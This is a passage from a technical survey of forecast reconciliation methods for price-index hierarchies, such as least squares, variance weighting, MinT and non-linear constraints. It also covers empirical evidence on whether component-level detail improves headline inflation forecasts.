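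$$\tilde{\mathbf y}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\1&2&-1\\1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}\hat{\mathbf y}$$

The new headline forecast is $(2\times0.30+0.20+0.18)/3=0.327$, with contributions of 0.173 from energy and 0.153 from the rest. The headline is two thirds of the direct forecast plus one third of the bottom-up forecast. Energy's new contribution is two thirds of its own forecast plus one third of the value implied by the other two forecasts, 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12.

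The same result follows from looking at the gap. With $\mathbf C=(1\;\;{-1}\;\;{-1})$, the product $\mathbf C\hat{\mathbf y}$ is the headline forecast minus the sum of the component forecasts, and

$$\tilde{\mathbf y}=\hat{\mathbf y}-\mathbf C'(\mathbf C\mathbf C')^{-1}\mathbf C\hat{\mathbf y}$$

so each of the three forecasts absorbs a third of the 0.08. *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020) sets out this way of writing reconciliation, as a correction of the base forecasts by a combination of their coherency errors.

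Ordinary least squares requires no estimate of the error covariances. Hyndman and colleagues justify it by assuming that the errors in the base forecasts approximately add up in the same way as the data, in which case the best weights do not depend on the error variances. If the errors added up exactly, though, the base forecasts would already be coherent and would not need reconciling. Without the assumption, the regression requires the covariance matrix of $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019) show in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization* that this matrix cannot be estimated.

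Splitting the gap equally makes little sense when components differ in size. With 59 items and a total, each series would absorb a sixtieth of a 0.08-point gap, or 0.0013 points. Because bread's share is only 0.17%, absorbing that amount would change its inflation forecast by 0.78 percentage points.

### Why the total squared error cannot rise

Least squares nevertheless comes with a guarantee. The three forecasts are the coordinates of a point in space. All coherent triples, those with $y_H=y_E+y_R$, lie on a plane, and so does the actual outcome $\mathbf y$, because the published data add up.

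Least squares moves the base forecast $\hat{\mathbf y}$ to the nearest point $\tilde{\mathbf y}$ on the plane. The shortest path from a point to a plane meets it at a right angle, so the base forecast, the reconciled forecast and the outcome form a triangle with its right angle at the reconciled forecast. By Pythagoras,

$$\lVert\mathbf y-\hat{\mathbf y}\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbf y-\tilde{\mathbf y}\rVert^2+\lVert\tilde{\mathbf y}-\hat{\mathbf y}\rVert^2$$

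The left side is the total squared error of the base forecasts. The first term on the right is the total squared error after reconciliation, and the second is the sum of the squared adjustments. Reconciliation therefore reduces the total squared error by exactly that sum, whatever the outcome, and leaves it unchanged only if the base forecasts were already coherent. This holds for any number of series and any linear constraint. Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021) developed this geometry in *Forecast reconciliation*, and *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the same split for a whole history of forecast errors.

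Individual series can still get worse. Suppose the outcome is 0.30 for the headline, 0.10 for energy's contribution and 0.20 for the rest's.

| | Headline | Energy | Rest | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 | |
| Error of base forecast | 0.000 | 0.100 | −0.020 | 0.0104 |
| Error after least squares | 0.027 | 0.073 | −0.047 | 0.0083 |

The headline forecast was exactly right, and reconciliation made it wrong. The forecast for the rest also got worse, but the improvement in the energy forecast outweighed both losses. A central bank judged on its headline forecast would have preferred not to reconcile.

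The guaranteed gain may also be small. It equals the squared gap divided by the number of series, which is 0.0021 here. With 59 items and a total, the same gap would guarantee a gain of only 0.0001.

The guarantee also depends on the units. If energy actually contributes 0.24 and the rest 0.18, for a headline of 0.42, least squares lowers the total squared error in contributions from 0.0160 to 0.0139. But it moves the energy inflation forecast from 2.0% to 1.73%, further from the outcome of 2.4%, and raises the total squared error in inflation rates from 0.17 to 0.45. A forecaster can instead apply least squares to the inflation rates, with the shares in $\mathbf S$. The reconciled headline is then 0.344%, energy stays close to 2.0%, and the rest falls to 0.160%. Because energy has a small share, changing its inflation rate does little to close the gap, so least squares barely adjusts the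 forecast that is probably the least reliable.

### Weighting by past accuracy

The remedy is to let unreliable forecasts absorb more of the gap. If $\mathbf W$ is the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors, the general solution is

$$\tilde{\mathbf y}=\hat{\mathbf y}-\mathbf W\mathbf C'(\mathbf C\mathbf W\mathbf C')^{-1}\mathbf C\hat{\mathbf y}$$

Least squares sets $\mathbf W$ to the identity matrix. Variance weighting puts each series' error variance on the diagonal and sets every covariance to zero, so reconciliation closes the gap by adjusting each series in proportion to its error variance.

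Suppose the error variances in the example are 0.04 for the headline, 0.04 for energy's contribution and 0.01 for the rest's. They sum to 0.09, so reconciliation adjusts the headline by four ninths of the 0.08 gap, energy by another four ninths and the rest by one ninth. The reconciled forecasts are 0.336, 0.164 and 0.171. Dividing by the shares gives inflation rates of 1.64% for energy and 0.190% for the rest. Unlike least squares, variance weighting gives the same answer whether the forecasts are expressed as contributions or as inflation rates, provided the variances are in the same units as the forecasts.

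It also avoids large changes to the forecasts for small items. If bread's inflation forecast typically misses by one point, its contribution typically misses by 0.0017 points. With an error variance of 0.05 across all the series, bread's inflation forecast would change by about 0.003 points to help close a gap of 0.08, instead of 0.78.

A forecaster can also keep a forecast unchanged in reconciliation by setting its variance to zero. Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues call such forecasts immutable. If a central bank keeps its published headline forecast of 0.30, the reconciled forecasts are 0.136 for energy and 0.164 for the rest. The same method suits a regulated electricity price when the regulator has already announced the change.

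The geometric guarantee also holds for variance weighting, which can never raise the sum of squared errors when each squared error is divided by its variance. It can raise the unweighted sum, and in the example it does so if the rest's contribution turns out below 0.122.

### Minimum-trace reconciliation

Setting the covariances to zero ignores a basic feature of a price index. A jump in petrol prices that nobody foresaw causes an error in the energy forecast and the same error in the headline forecast. Minimum-trace reconciliation, or MinT, uses the covariances. Wickramasuriya and colleagues choose the $\mathbf G$ that minimises the total expected squared error, among those that keep unbiased forecasts unbiased:

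$$\min_{\mathbf G}\ \mathrm{tr}\left(\mathbf S\mathbf G\mathbf W\mathbf G'\mathbf S'\right)\ \text{ subject to }\ \mathbf G\mathbf S=\mathbf I,\qquad \mathbf G=(\mathbf S'\mathbf W^{-1}\mathbf S)^{-1}\mathbf S'\mathbf W^{-1}$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which here are the error variances of the reconciled forecasts. The solution gives the same forecasts as the general formula above with the full matrix $\mathbf W$.

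We can see the effect of the covariances by splitting each error into an unforeseeable surprise and an avoidable model error, all independent of one another. If the surprises have variances of 0.030 for energy and 0.008 for the rest, and the model errors have variances of 0.002 for the headline, 0.010 for energy and 0.002 for the rest, the total variances are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01, as before. The surprises add up across the index, so the gap between the forecasts comes only from the model errors. MinT divides that gap in proportion to the variances of those errors, 1:5:1.

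| Method | Headline | Energy: contribution | Energy: inflation | Rest: contribution | Rest: inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 0.300 | 0.200 | 2.00% | 0.180 | 0.200% |
| Bottom-up | 0.380 | 0.200 | 2.00% | 0.180 | 0.200% |
| Least squares | 0.327 | 0.173 | 1.73% | 0.153 | 0.170% |
| Variance weighting | 0.336 | 0.164 | 1.64% | 0.171 | 0.190% |
| MinT | 0.311 | 0.143 | 1.43% | 0.169 | 0.187% |

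If these variances are correct, the error variances that a forecaster should expect on average are:

| Method | Headline | Energy | Rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| Least squares | 0.0402 | 0.0349 | 0.0102 | 0.0853 |
| Variance weighting | 0.0410 | 0.0339 | 0.0097 | 0.0846 |
| MinT | 0.0397 | 0.0329 | 0.0097 | 0.0823 |

Only MinT improves the forecasts of all three series, reducing RMSE by just 0.4% for the headline and by 9% for energy. Variance weighting makes the headline forecast worse on average because it treats the headline's large variance as the result of a poor model, when most of it comes from surprises in energy prices.

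*An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation* (Ando and Narita, 2022) shows that MinT minimises each series' error variance separately. A user who cares mostly about the headline can therefore give its error extra weight in the sum without changing the reconciled forecasts. This is because any method that keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased subtracts some multiple of the gap from each base forecast. The best multiple for a series is the coefficient from regressing its base error on the gap, and each series has its own regression. In the example, the coefficients are 1/7 for the headline, −5/7 for energy and −1/7 for the rest.

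*Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (2021) proves that dropping the unbiasedness requirement further lowers the expected squared error of every series. The forecaster then has to estimate the average size of the base forecasts and outcomes in addition to the error covariances.

MinT also gives a range for each forecast. If the base errors are normally distributed, the reconciled errors are too, with the variances in the last row of the table. The whole distribution is then coherent. If the errors have another distribution, the forecaster can simulate many sets of base forecasts and reconcile each one.

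### What each method has to estimate

MinT's advantage depends on knowing $\mathbf W$. The count below is for an index with 59 items and a total.

| Method | What the forecaster must estimate | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | Nothing | 0 |
| Top-down | Proportions | 58 |
| Least squares | Nothing | 0 |
| Variance weighting | Error variances | 60 |
| MinT | Error variances and covariances | 1,830 |

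In practice, forecasters estimate $\mathbf W$ from the models' errors on the data used to fit them, usually for forecasts one month ahead. These errors are too small if a model has many parameters, and Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues note that many users now take errors from a rolling test instead. For all 424 US indices in Barkan and colleagues' data, $\mathbf W$ has 90,100 distinct entries. The longest training sample is only 212 months, and an estimate of $\mathbf W$ has no inverse when there are fewer months than series.

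The usual remedy is shrinkage, which multiplies every estimated covariance by $1-\lambda$ and leaves the variances unchanged. Here $\lambda$ ranges from 0 (full MinT) to 1 (variance weighting). In the example, $\lambda=0.5$ gives 0.332, 0.162 and 0.171, which moves the headline 86% of the way from its MinT value to its variance-weighted one. When the covariances are halved, the surprises no longer cancel out of the gap, so even moderate shrinkage can lose much of what MinT gains from using the covariances.

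MinT also assumes that the base forecasts are right on average given the whole history of every series. Nguyen and colleagues call this a very strong requirement, because separate models ignore the other series' histories. The assumption also matters for where the gains from reconciliation come from.

### Shares that move

Next month's shares are known when the forecaster reconciles next month's changes, so the constraint is exact. The shares for the month after depend on next month's prices:

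$$s_{i,t+1}=s_{i,t}\times\frac{1+x_i}{1+x_P}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_P$ are next month's changes in the child and the parent, as fractions. With the variance-weighted forecasts, energy's share would rise from 0.1000 to 0.1013. A forecaster can reconcile one month, update the shares and go on to the next. In quiet months, skipping the update costs a few thousandths of a point, but after a 20% jump in energy prices the error can exceed a tenth of a point.

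Cost weights do not need this updating. Because the aggregation weights stay fixed until the next January, forecast cost weights and their changes must add up across items at any horizon. The changes also add up over time, since a quarter's change is the sum of three monthly changes. A forecaster can therefore reconcile monthly and quarterly forecasts for all the indices in one linear problem, the type that *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* covers. Share-weighted percentage changes add up only across items, and log changes add up only over months.

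Past errors also need adjusting for changes in the shares. If energy's share was 7.0% for part of the sample and 7.7% for the rest, its contribution errors have different scales in the two periods. It is safer to estimate the error covariances for inflation rates and then multiply each covariance by the current shares of the two components involved.

### Next year's weights

If a forecast runs past January and the new weights are still unpublished, the proof above no longer applies, because the outcome will not lie on the plane the forecaster reconciles to.

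Suppose energy's share will be 0.08 under the new weights, but the forecaster uses the old share of 0.10. Energy prices will rise 5%, other prices will not change, and the headline will rise 0.40%. All three base forecasts are exactly right, but at the old share energy contributes 0.50 percentage points, 0.10 more than the headline forecast. Reconciling by least squares in contributions makes all three forecasts wrong, raising the headline to 0.433%, cutting energy to 4.67% and lowering the rest to −0.04%.

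The error is usually much smaller. If a January update changed energy's 7.4% share by a twentieth of its value, and energy prices moved by 5%, the adding-up rule would be off by about 0.02 percentage points. That matters only if the base forecasts are already nearly coherent. A cautious forecaster could reconcile only the forecasts up to December, or forecast the weights as Brüggemann and Lütkepohl did.

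Chain linking creates a further difficulty for yearly inflation. Let $T$ be the month of the forecast, $v$ the pivot month, and $a_i$ and $a_i'$ the old and new aggregation weights. Then

$$\frac{I_{P,T+12}}{I_{P,T}}=\frac{\sum_i a_iI_{i,v}}{\sum_i a_iI_{i,T}}\times\frac{\sum_i a'_iI_{i,T+12}}{\sum_i a'_iI_{i,v}}$$

If all the base forecasts are monthly, the forecaster can solve two linear problems, one on each side of the pivot month, and multiply the results. But a headline forecast from a survey often covers the whole year, so it constrains the product of the two ratios, which is not linear in the unknowns.

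### Overlapping aggregates

A forecaster can still reconcile indices that cut across the main tree, such as energy. *Forecasting hierarchies* recommends treating them as separate, crossed hierarchies. The matrix $\mathbf C$ handles these easily because each row can encode any linear relation between the series. One row can make the eight major groups add up to the headline, another can make food, energy and everything else add up to it, and a third can make gasoline, electricity and the other energy items add up to energy.

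The forecaster has to leave out any row that follows from the others, because otherwise $\mathbf C\mathbf W\mathbf C'$ has no inverse. Items that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes without weights, such as white bread, have no row, so reconciliation cannot adjust their forecasts.

Overlap also creates near-copies of the headline, such as the nine "all items less" indices in Barkan and colleagues' US data. As an extreme case, suppose all nine had the same forecast as the headline, 0.30. Least squares would count that forecast ten times, and the reconciled figures would be 0.304, 0.162 and 0.142 instead of 0.327, 0.173 and 0.153. The extra indices add no information, yet they pull the sum of the components almost to the headline forecast. Variance weighting has the same fault. MinT can correct for it, but only if the forecaster accurately estimates the very high correlations between the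 copies' errors.

### Curved constraints

Some constraints on a price index are not flat. Log changes are the simplest case. If $x_i$ is a child's log change in percent, the parent's log change is exactly

$$x_P=100\log\sum_i s_i\,e^{x_i/100}$$

which is a curved surface. Until recently, the theory of reconciliation covered only linear constraints. Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*, extend it to any system of constraints $g(\mathbf z)=0$. They again look for the nearest coherent point:

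$$\tilde{\mathbf y}=\arg\min_{\mathbf z}\ (\mathbf z-\hat{\mathbf y})'\mathbf W^{-1}(\mathbf z-\hat{\mathbf y})\ \text{ subject to }\ g(\mathbf z)=0$$

There is generally no formula for the nearest point on a curved surface, so the program replaces the surface with a flat one at the current guess, takes a step toward the solution of that linear problem, and repeats until the guess stops moving. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) notes that a nearest point may not exist or may not be unique, although this is unlikely to cause trouble for forecasts that already nearly add up.

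Pythagoras no longer applies, because the outcome, the reconciled forecast and the base forecast need not form a right angle. Nespoli and colleagues write the squared error of the base forecast as

$$\lVert\mathbf y-\hat{\mathbf y}\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbf y-\tilde{\mathbf y}\rVert^2+\lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert^2+2\boldsymbol\delta'(\mathbf y-\tilde{\mathbf y}),\qquad \boldsymbol\delta=\tilde{\mathbf y}-\hat{\mathbf y}$$

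The last term is zero on a flat surface but can be negative on a curved one. Reconciliation raises the total error if this term is negative and larger in magnitude than $\lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert^2$.

Both groups prove that the guarantee still holds when the surface is the edge of a convex region (one without dents) and the base forecast lies outside it. The surface then bends away from the base forecast, so the angle at the reconciled forecast between the base forecast and the outcome is at least a right angle, and the base forecast is always farther from the outcome than the reconciled forecast is. If the base forecast lies inside the region, Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues show that reconciliation still lowers the error when the outcome falls within a certain ball around the reconciled forecast. The ball is larger when the surface is flatter and when the base forecast is farther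 from it.

For log changes, the region is convex and consists of the points where the headline forecast is above the figure that the component forecasts imply. If the worked example's base forecasts are read as log changes, the headline forecast is 0.30 and the components imply 0.381, so the forecasts lie outside the region and the guarantee holds. But good separate forecasts tend to lie inside it. Nespoli and colleagues show this with the curve $z_2=z_1^2$. The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, so the best separate forecasts lie inside the curve. Similarly, the average headline log change is higher than the headline implied by the average component changes. If energy's typical forecast error is 4 points and its share is 0.10, the difference is about 0.007 points. Ordinary model errors are much larger, so in practice a base forecast could fall on either side.

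The lack of a guarantee hardly matters here. Suppose the headline forecast were 0.46, about 0.08 above what the components imply. Reconciliation could raise the total error only if the surface rose by at least half that gap, which would require energy inflation, relative to the rest, to differ from its reconciled forecast by more than 9 points in one month. A smaller gap would make an increase in error more likely, but the adjustment and any harm from it would also be smaller.

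Switching to cost weights removes the curve but requires another correction. A model of log changes forecasts the average log, and converting that to a price level gives a figure below the average level. For lettuce, with a typical error of 16%, the shortfall is about 1.3%.

The non-linear method would be more useful for a survey forecast that spans a January, or for next year's weights. A forecaster could treat energy's new share $s$ as another unknown with its own error variance in the constraint $y_H=s\,x_E+(1-s)\,x_R$, where $x_E$ and $x_R$ are the two inflation rates. In the example with perfect forecasts and a wrong share, suppose the price forecasts have the same variances as before and the share has a typical error of 0.02. One linear step lowers the share only from 0.100 to about 0.098, although the true share is 0.080, because the price forecasts are much less certain and so receive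 most of the adjustment.

That surface is a saddle, so the theorem about convex regions does not cover it. The closest evidence is Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues' simulation of a ratio, which is also neither convex nor concave. Reconciled forecasts were closer to the truth than base forecasts in more than 79% of draws even in the least favourable setting, and more than 85% in most others. To check a particular forecast, Nespoli and colleagues draw many possible outcomes from a coherent predictive distribution and count how often reconciling would lower the error.

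Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues also applied the method to Australian unemployment rates, which are ratios of series in two overlapping hierarchies. Variance weighting lowered the average relative RMSE by about 2% at horizons of 1, 12 and 24 months. MinT with shrinkage lowered it by 3% at one month but raised it by about 1% at the longer horizons. Least squares raised it by 3%, 6% and 9% at the three horizons, although the paper's text describes an improvement. Least squares probably did worse because the data mix percentages with counts of people. It mainly limits errors in the series with the largest numbers, while the average gives every series equal weight.

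## Does component detail improve the headline forecast?

Economists cannot tell from theory whether direct or bottom-up forecasts from estimated models will be more accurate, so they have compared the two on past data, first in Europe and the United States and more recently in Latin America. The average difference in accuracy is small, and which method is more accurate depends on the horizon, the model, the number of components and the period.

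### Twenty years of euro-area tests

For the euro area's headline index, the Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices, Hubrich (2005) found that adding up component forecasts did not necessarily improve forecasts of yearly inflation twelve months ahead. According to *Forecasting Inflation from Disaggregated Data* (Martínez-Rivera, González-Molano and Caicedo-García, 2023), Hubrich's explanation was that the models left out common shocks, so the component errors did not cancel. Benalal and colleagues (2004) found that forecasting the index directly worked better at long horizons, but their results were mixed at short ones. Components looked more useful for core inflation, which leaves out energy and unprocessed food.

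Hendry and Hubrich added the components' past values to the headline equation, which improved forecasts of euro-area and US inflation in some situations but not others. Bermingham and D'Agostino (2014) suspected that short euro-area samples explained the mixed results, and they reported clear evidence for bottom-up forecasts in the euro area and the United States. Espasa and Mayo-Burgos disagreed, arguing that detail helps only if the model also captures what the components have in common.

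The 2020 comparison by Chalmovianský and colleagues at the European Central Bank (ECB) used the data available at each of 56 quarterly forecasting rounds, from June 2005 to March 2019. The table gives the RMSE of their five-component model divided by that of their headline model.

| Months ahead | Euro area | France | Germany | Italy | Netherlands | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
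| 3 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 36 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

For the euro area as a whole, the two models did about equally well, with no statistically significant differences. In the five countries, component detail improved forecasts a lot one month ahead but hardly at all after a year. Country-specific effects, such as a change in the timing of sales, may partly average out across the euro area, which would reduce the component model's advantage there.

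Both models received the same assumed future path for consumer energy prices, taken from the ECB staff projections, which makes their forecasts more alike. Energy is the component most likely to separate a good component model from a bad one, and the shared path largely removes it from the comparison. The staff's own forecasts were much better than either model's at short range. Three months ahead, the component model's RMSE was 53% higher than the staff's, so the choice between direct and bottom-up forecasting mattered far less than the forecaster's other information.

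"Not significant" also means little with so few forecasts. If two forecasts have errors with similar variances and a correlation of $r$, and one has an RMSE lower by a fraction $\delta$, the Diebold–Mariano statistic over $T$ independent forecasts averages roughly

$$\frac{\delta\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

With 56 forecasts and a correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of forecast errors, the gap in root mean squared error has to be about 8% before the test statistic reaches the usual threshold of 2. The test would usually miss a true gain of 3% or 4%. At long horizons the forecasts overlap, which makes gains even harder to detect.

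### Point forecasts and ranges

Chalmovianský and colleagues found a clearer difference when they scored the whole predicted distribution. They used the log score, the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual outcome. The headline model scored better up to 18 months ahead, by a statistically significant margin. For inflation without food and energy, its lead was small but significant at most horizons.

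Two forecasts can have the same RMSE and very different log scores. If the errors are normal and both forecasts have the right centre, a predicted standard deviation that is one third too small lowers the average score by 0.22, and one that is 50% too large lowers it by 0.13. A bottom-up range is easy to get wrong because it depends on the correlations between component errors. In the earlier example with energy and everything else, changing that correlation from −0.5 to 1 nearly doubled the typical headline error without changing the point forecast.

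The evidence on ranges is mixed, however. Chalmovianský and colleagues say their result confirms earlier US findings, but the US studies they review favoured components. Ravazzolo and Vahey (2014) found that bottom-up methods gave better distributions for US consumer spending prices before the financial crisis, and Tallman and Zaman (2017) agreed. Studies of Poland, France, Germany and the United Kingdom also favoured components.

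### One month ahead and three months ahead

In Portugal, Duarte and Rua's bottom-up forecasts beat the direct forecast at horizons up to about five months, which fits the pattern in the five large euro countries. In Latin American tests, however, the direct forecast is often better at one month, and the component forecasts catch up at longer horizons.

Muñoz and Quiñónez (2025), in *Evaluación de pronóstico de inflación*, tested seven countries with monthly data from January 2016 to December 2024. They fitted ARIMA models, which use only a series' own past changes and errors, to yearly inflation in the headline and in each of its 12 or 13 main groups. Dividing their bottom-up RMSE by their direct RMSE gives:

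| Country | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Dominican Republic | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| El Salvador | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Guatemala | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Honduras | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Nicaragua | 1.37 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Panama | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Average | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

In Guatemala and Nicaragua, the one-month bottom-up forecast was even worse than the naive forecast of no change in yearly inflation. This may be partly because Muñoz and Quiñónez multiplied each group's yearly inflation by its weight in the official basket instead of its updated share. Suppose food has a basket weight of 30% and food prices have since risen 20% more than other prices. Food's true share is then 34%, and if food inflation is 10 points higher than inflation in the rest of the basket, the fixed weight understates headline inflation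 by 0.4 points. The direct forecasts' one-month RMSE was 0.57 in Guatemala and 0.54 in Nicaragua, so an error of 0.4 points would matter. The error from the weights does not grow with the horizon, so it would do the most harm at one month, when the other errors are smallest.

The bottom-up forecast was better at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall. One month ahead, it got the direction right more often than the direct forecast in six of the seven countries. In Panama it was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for the direct forecast. El Salvador was the exception at every horizon. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/38, which implies 38 forecasts per horizon, so each hit rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Muñoz and Quiñónez did not test whether any of the differences were statistically significant.

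### The model matters as much as the detail

Martínez-Rivera and his co-authors, at Colombia's central bank, split the index into 183 items. Their data start in 2011, and their forecasts run from March 2017 to November 2022. They fitted more than a dozen kinds of model to the headline and to every item, some with a set of 80 economic indicators as extra predictors. Three of the models are enough to show why other studies disagree. The first is an ARIMA, the second adds a few factors that summarise the extra predictors, and the third is a threshold autoregression, with one set of coefficients for high values and another for low ones. The figures are RMSEs for headline inflation.

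| Model | Forecast | 1 month | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Direct | 0.34 | 0.91 | 1.68 | 2.34 | 3.10 |
| ARIMA | Bottom-up | 0.66 | 1.26 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.42 |
| With factors | Direct | 0.49 | 1.08 | 2.09 | 3.21 | 4.71 |
| With factors | Bottom-up | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 2.17 | 2.94 |
| Threshold | Direct | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1.79 | 2.26 | 2.78 |
| Threshold | Bottom-up | 0.52 | 1.09 | 1.99 | 10.58 | 78.76 |

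The direct forecast is more accurate than the bottom-up forecast at every horizon with ARIMA models, but less accurate at every horizon with factors. The answer therefore depends on the forecasting method, which a test of only one method would not have shown.

The bottom-up factor forecast's improvement over the direct one is less impressive than it looks because the direct factor model was poor. At twelve months, its RMSE was 50% higher than the plain ARIMA's. It is fairer to compare the bottom-up factor forecast with the direct ARIMA, and the gain at twelve months is then 5%. The factors probably did less damage in the item models because the estimation errors of 183 equations partly average out.

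The threshold model shows the opposite risk. At twelve months, its bottom-up RMSE was 28 times the direct RMSE because the forecasts for some items diverged. One divergent item forecast among 183 can make the aggregate forecast badly wrong, so a forecaster who models items automatically needs some check for implausible values.

Martínez-Rivera and colleagues compared every forecast with the direct model that turned out best at each horizon. The best bottom-up model's RMSE was 29% higher at one month, about equal at three, 15% lower at six, 4% lower at nine and 5% higher at twelve. For core inflation, which leaves out food and regulated prices, the one-month gap was only 8%, so those prices account for much of the short-range weakness. Beyond six months, most bottom-up forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the best direct one. *Forecasting Inflation from Disaggregated Data* (Martinez-Rivera,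 González-Molano and Caicedo-García, 2025) extended the exercise to the United States and the United Kingdom and similarly found that bottom-up forecasts did as well as direct ones, and in some cases better.

### How far down to go

Single-country studies disagree about the best level of detail. In Portugal, accuracy improved with more components. Durán and colleagues (2012) found the same for Mexico, where using 77 groups gave the most accurate forecasts four or more months ahead. But for Colombia, Alonso and Rivera (2017) preferred nine broad groups.

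In *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning*, Boaretto and Medeiros (2023) varied both the level of detail and the model, which makes their Brazilian test more informative. They forecast the headline directly, from three categories (regulated prices, other goods and services that are traded internationally, and those that are not), from nine groups, and from 19 subgroups. The inputs included 89 economic series and Focus, the central bank's survey of professional forecasters. They weighted the components with the latest weights available at the time of each forecast.

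The next table gives the RMSE for inflation accumulated over twelve months, divided by the survey's RMSE. The adaptive lasso is a regression that drops weak predictors, and a random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees. The last row of each block averages the survey and all the methods tried at that depth, so it doesn't require choosing the best one.

| Method | Headline | 3 categories | 9 groups | 19 subgroups |
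|---|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2014 to February 2020** | | | | |
| Autoregression | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.79 |
| Adaptive lasso | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| Random forest | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Average of methods | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.34 |
| **March 2020 to June 2022** | | | | |
| Autoregression | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| Adaptive lasso | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
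| Average of methods | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Before the pandemic, the direct forecast was best with every method. Afterwards, the three-category forecast was at least as good as any other in every row, with an RMSE between 3% and 13% below that of the direct forecast. The forecast from 19 subgroups was never best. Finer detail raised the RMSE most for the autoregression, which in both periods had an RMSE about a third higher with 19 subgroups than with the direct forecast.

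The lasso picked up the yearly rise in school fees only when it forecast the non-traded category. But better component forecasts do not necessarily improve the headline forecast. Over the whole period and all horizons, the random forest's RMSE was 17% below an autoregression's for non-traded prices and 15% below for traded ones. Its bottom-up headline forecast was still no better than its direct one (0.923 against 0.918), because the random forest also improved the direct forecast.

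For the current month, the component models did badly. The adaptive lasso's RMSE was 0.94 times the survey's when it forecast the headline directly, but 1.22 times when it forecast nine component groups and 1.38 times with 19. The survey is the most valuable predictor at short range, but it is of limited use to a component model because it covers headline inflation and has no long record of component forecasts.

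### Whether components help more in turbulent times

The Brazilian table suggests that component detail helps when inflation is volatile. Joseph and colleagues (2021) fed UK item indices and 43 economic series into a wide set of models. Martínez-Rivera and colleagues report that this study and a similar South African one both found non-linear methods particularly useful in a crisis. Watson's finding that sector detail would have improved forecasts of the 2021 surge is also consistent with this pattern.

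Turbulence alone may not explain the improvement. Brazilian inflation also rose sharply in 2015 and fell fast from late 2016, and components did not help then. The models had about ten years of data in 2014 and sixteen by 2020, so longer samples may explain some of the improvement. The later Brazilian window covers only 28 months, little more than two non-overlapping twelve-month forecast periods. Boaretto and Medeiros tested each forecast against the survey but did not test components against the direct forecast.

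The financial crisis is a counterexample. When Chalmovianský and colleagues computed the RMSE over moving five-year windows, the headline model had the lower RMSE in the windows centred on 2011, because its errors fell faster after the shock. In Colombia, the best direct forecast beat the best bottom-up one at every horizon before 2020. From 2020 the gap narrowed to about 6% or less beyond the first month, but did not reverse.

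### Individual price quotes

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (July 2026) uses the roughly 90,000 price quotes that UK statisticians collect each month. Products come and go too often for a model to follow each one, so the paper summarises each month's price changes in 11 broad spending categories with 11 numbers per category: the fraction of prices that did not change, the mean of the changes that occurred, and the nine deciles of those changes. With twelve months of history, that makes 1,452 predictors.

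They used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. They trained a separate model for every horizon from 1 to 24 months on the latest ten years of data. They compared these models with a seasonal ARIMA, whose form they re-selected as new data arrived, and with the same tree method applied to 36 economic series.

The trees forecast the headline directly instead of adding up component forecasts, so the test measures only whether component information helps. The first two columns of figures show the mean absolute error of the price-quote forecast divided by that of the ARIMA.

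| Months ahead | Quotes against ARIMA, 2015–19 | Quotes against ARIMA, 2020–24 | Adding quotes to a combination, 2015–19 | Adding quotes to a combination, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 18 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 24 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 0.96 |

The quotes were less accurate than the ARIMA at all 24 horizons before 2020 and more accurate at 23 of them after 2020. Neither method predicted the surge in inflation. The quotes' advantage came in 2023, when they implied a gradual fall in inflation and the ARIMA forecast that it would stay high. The largest gains, at 21 months and beyond, are due in large part to a jump in the ARIMA's error, from 0.47 points at 20 months to 0.65 at 21, while the quotes' error barely changed.

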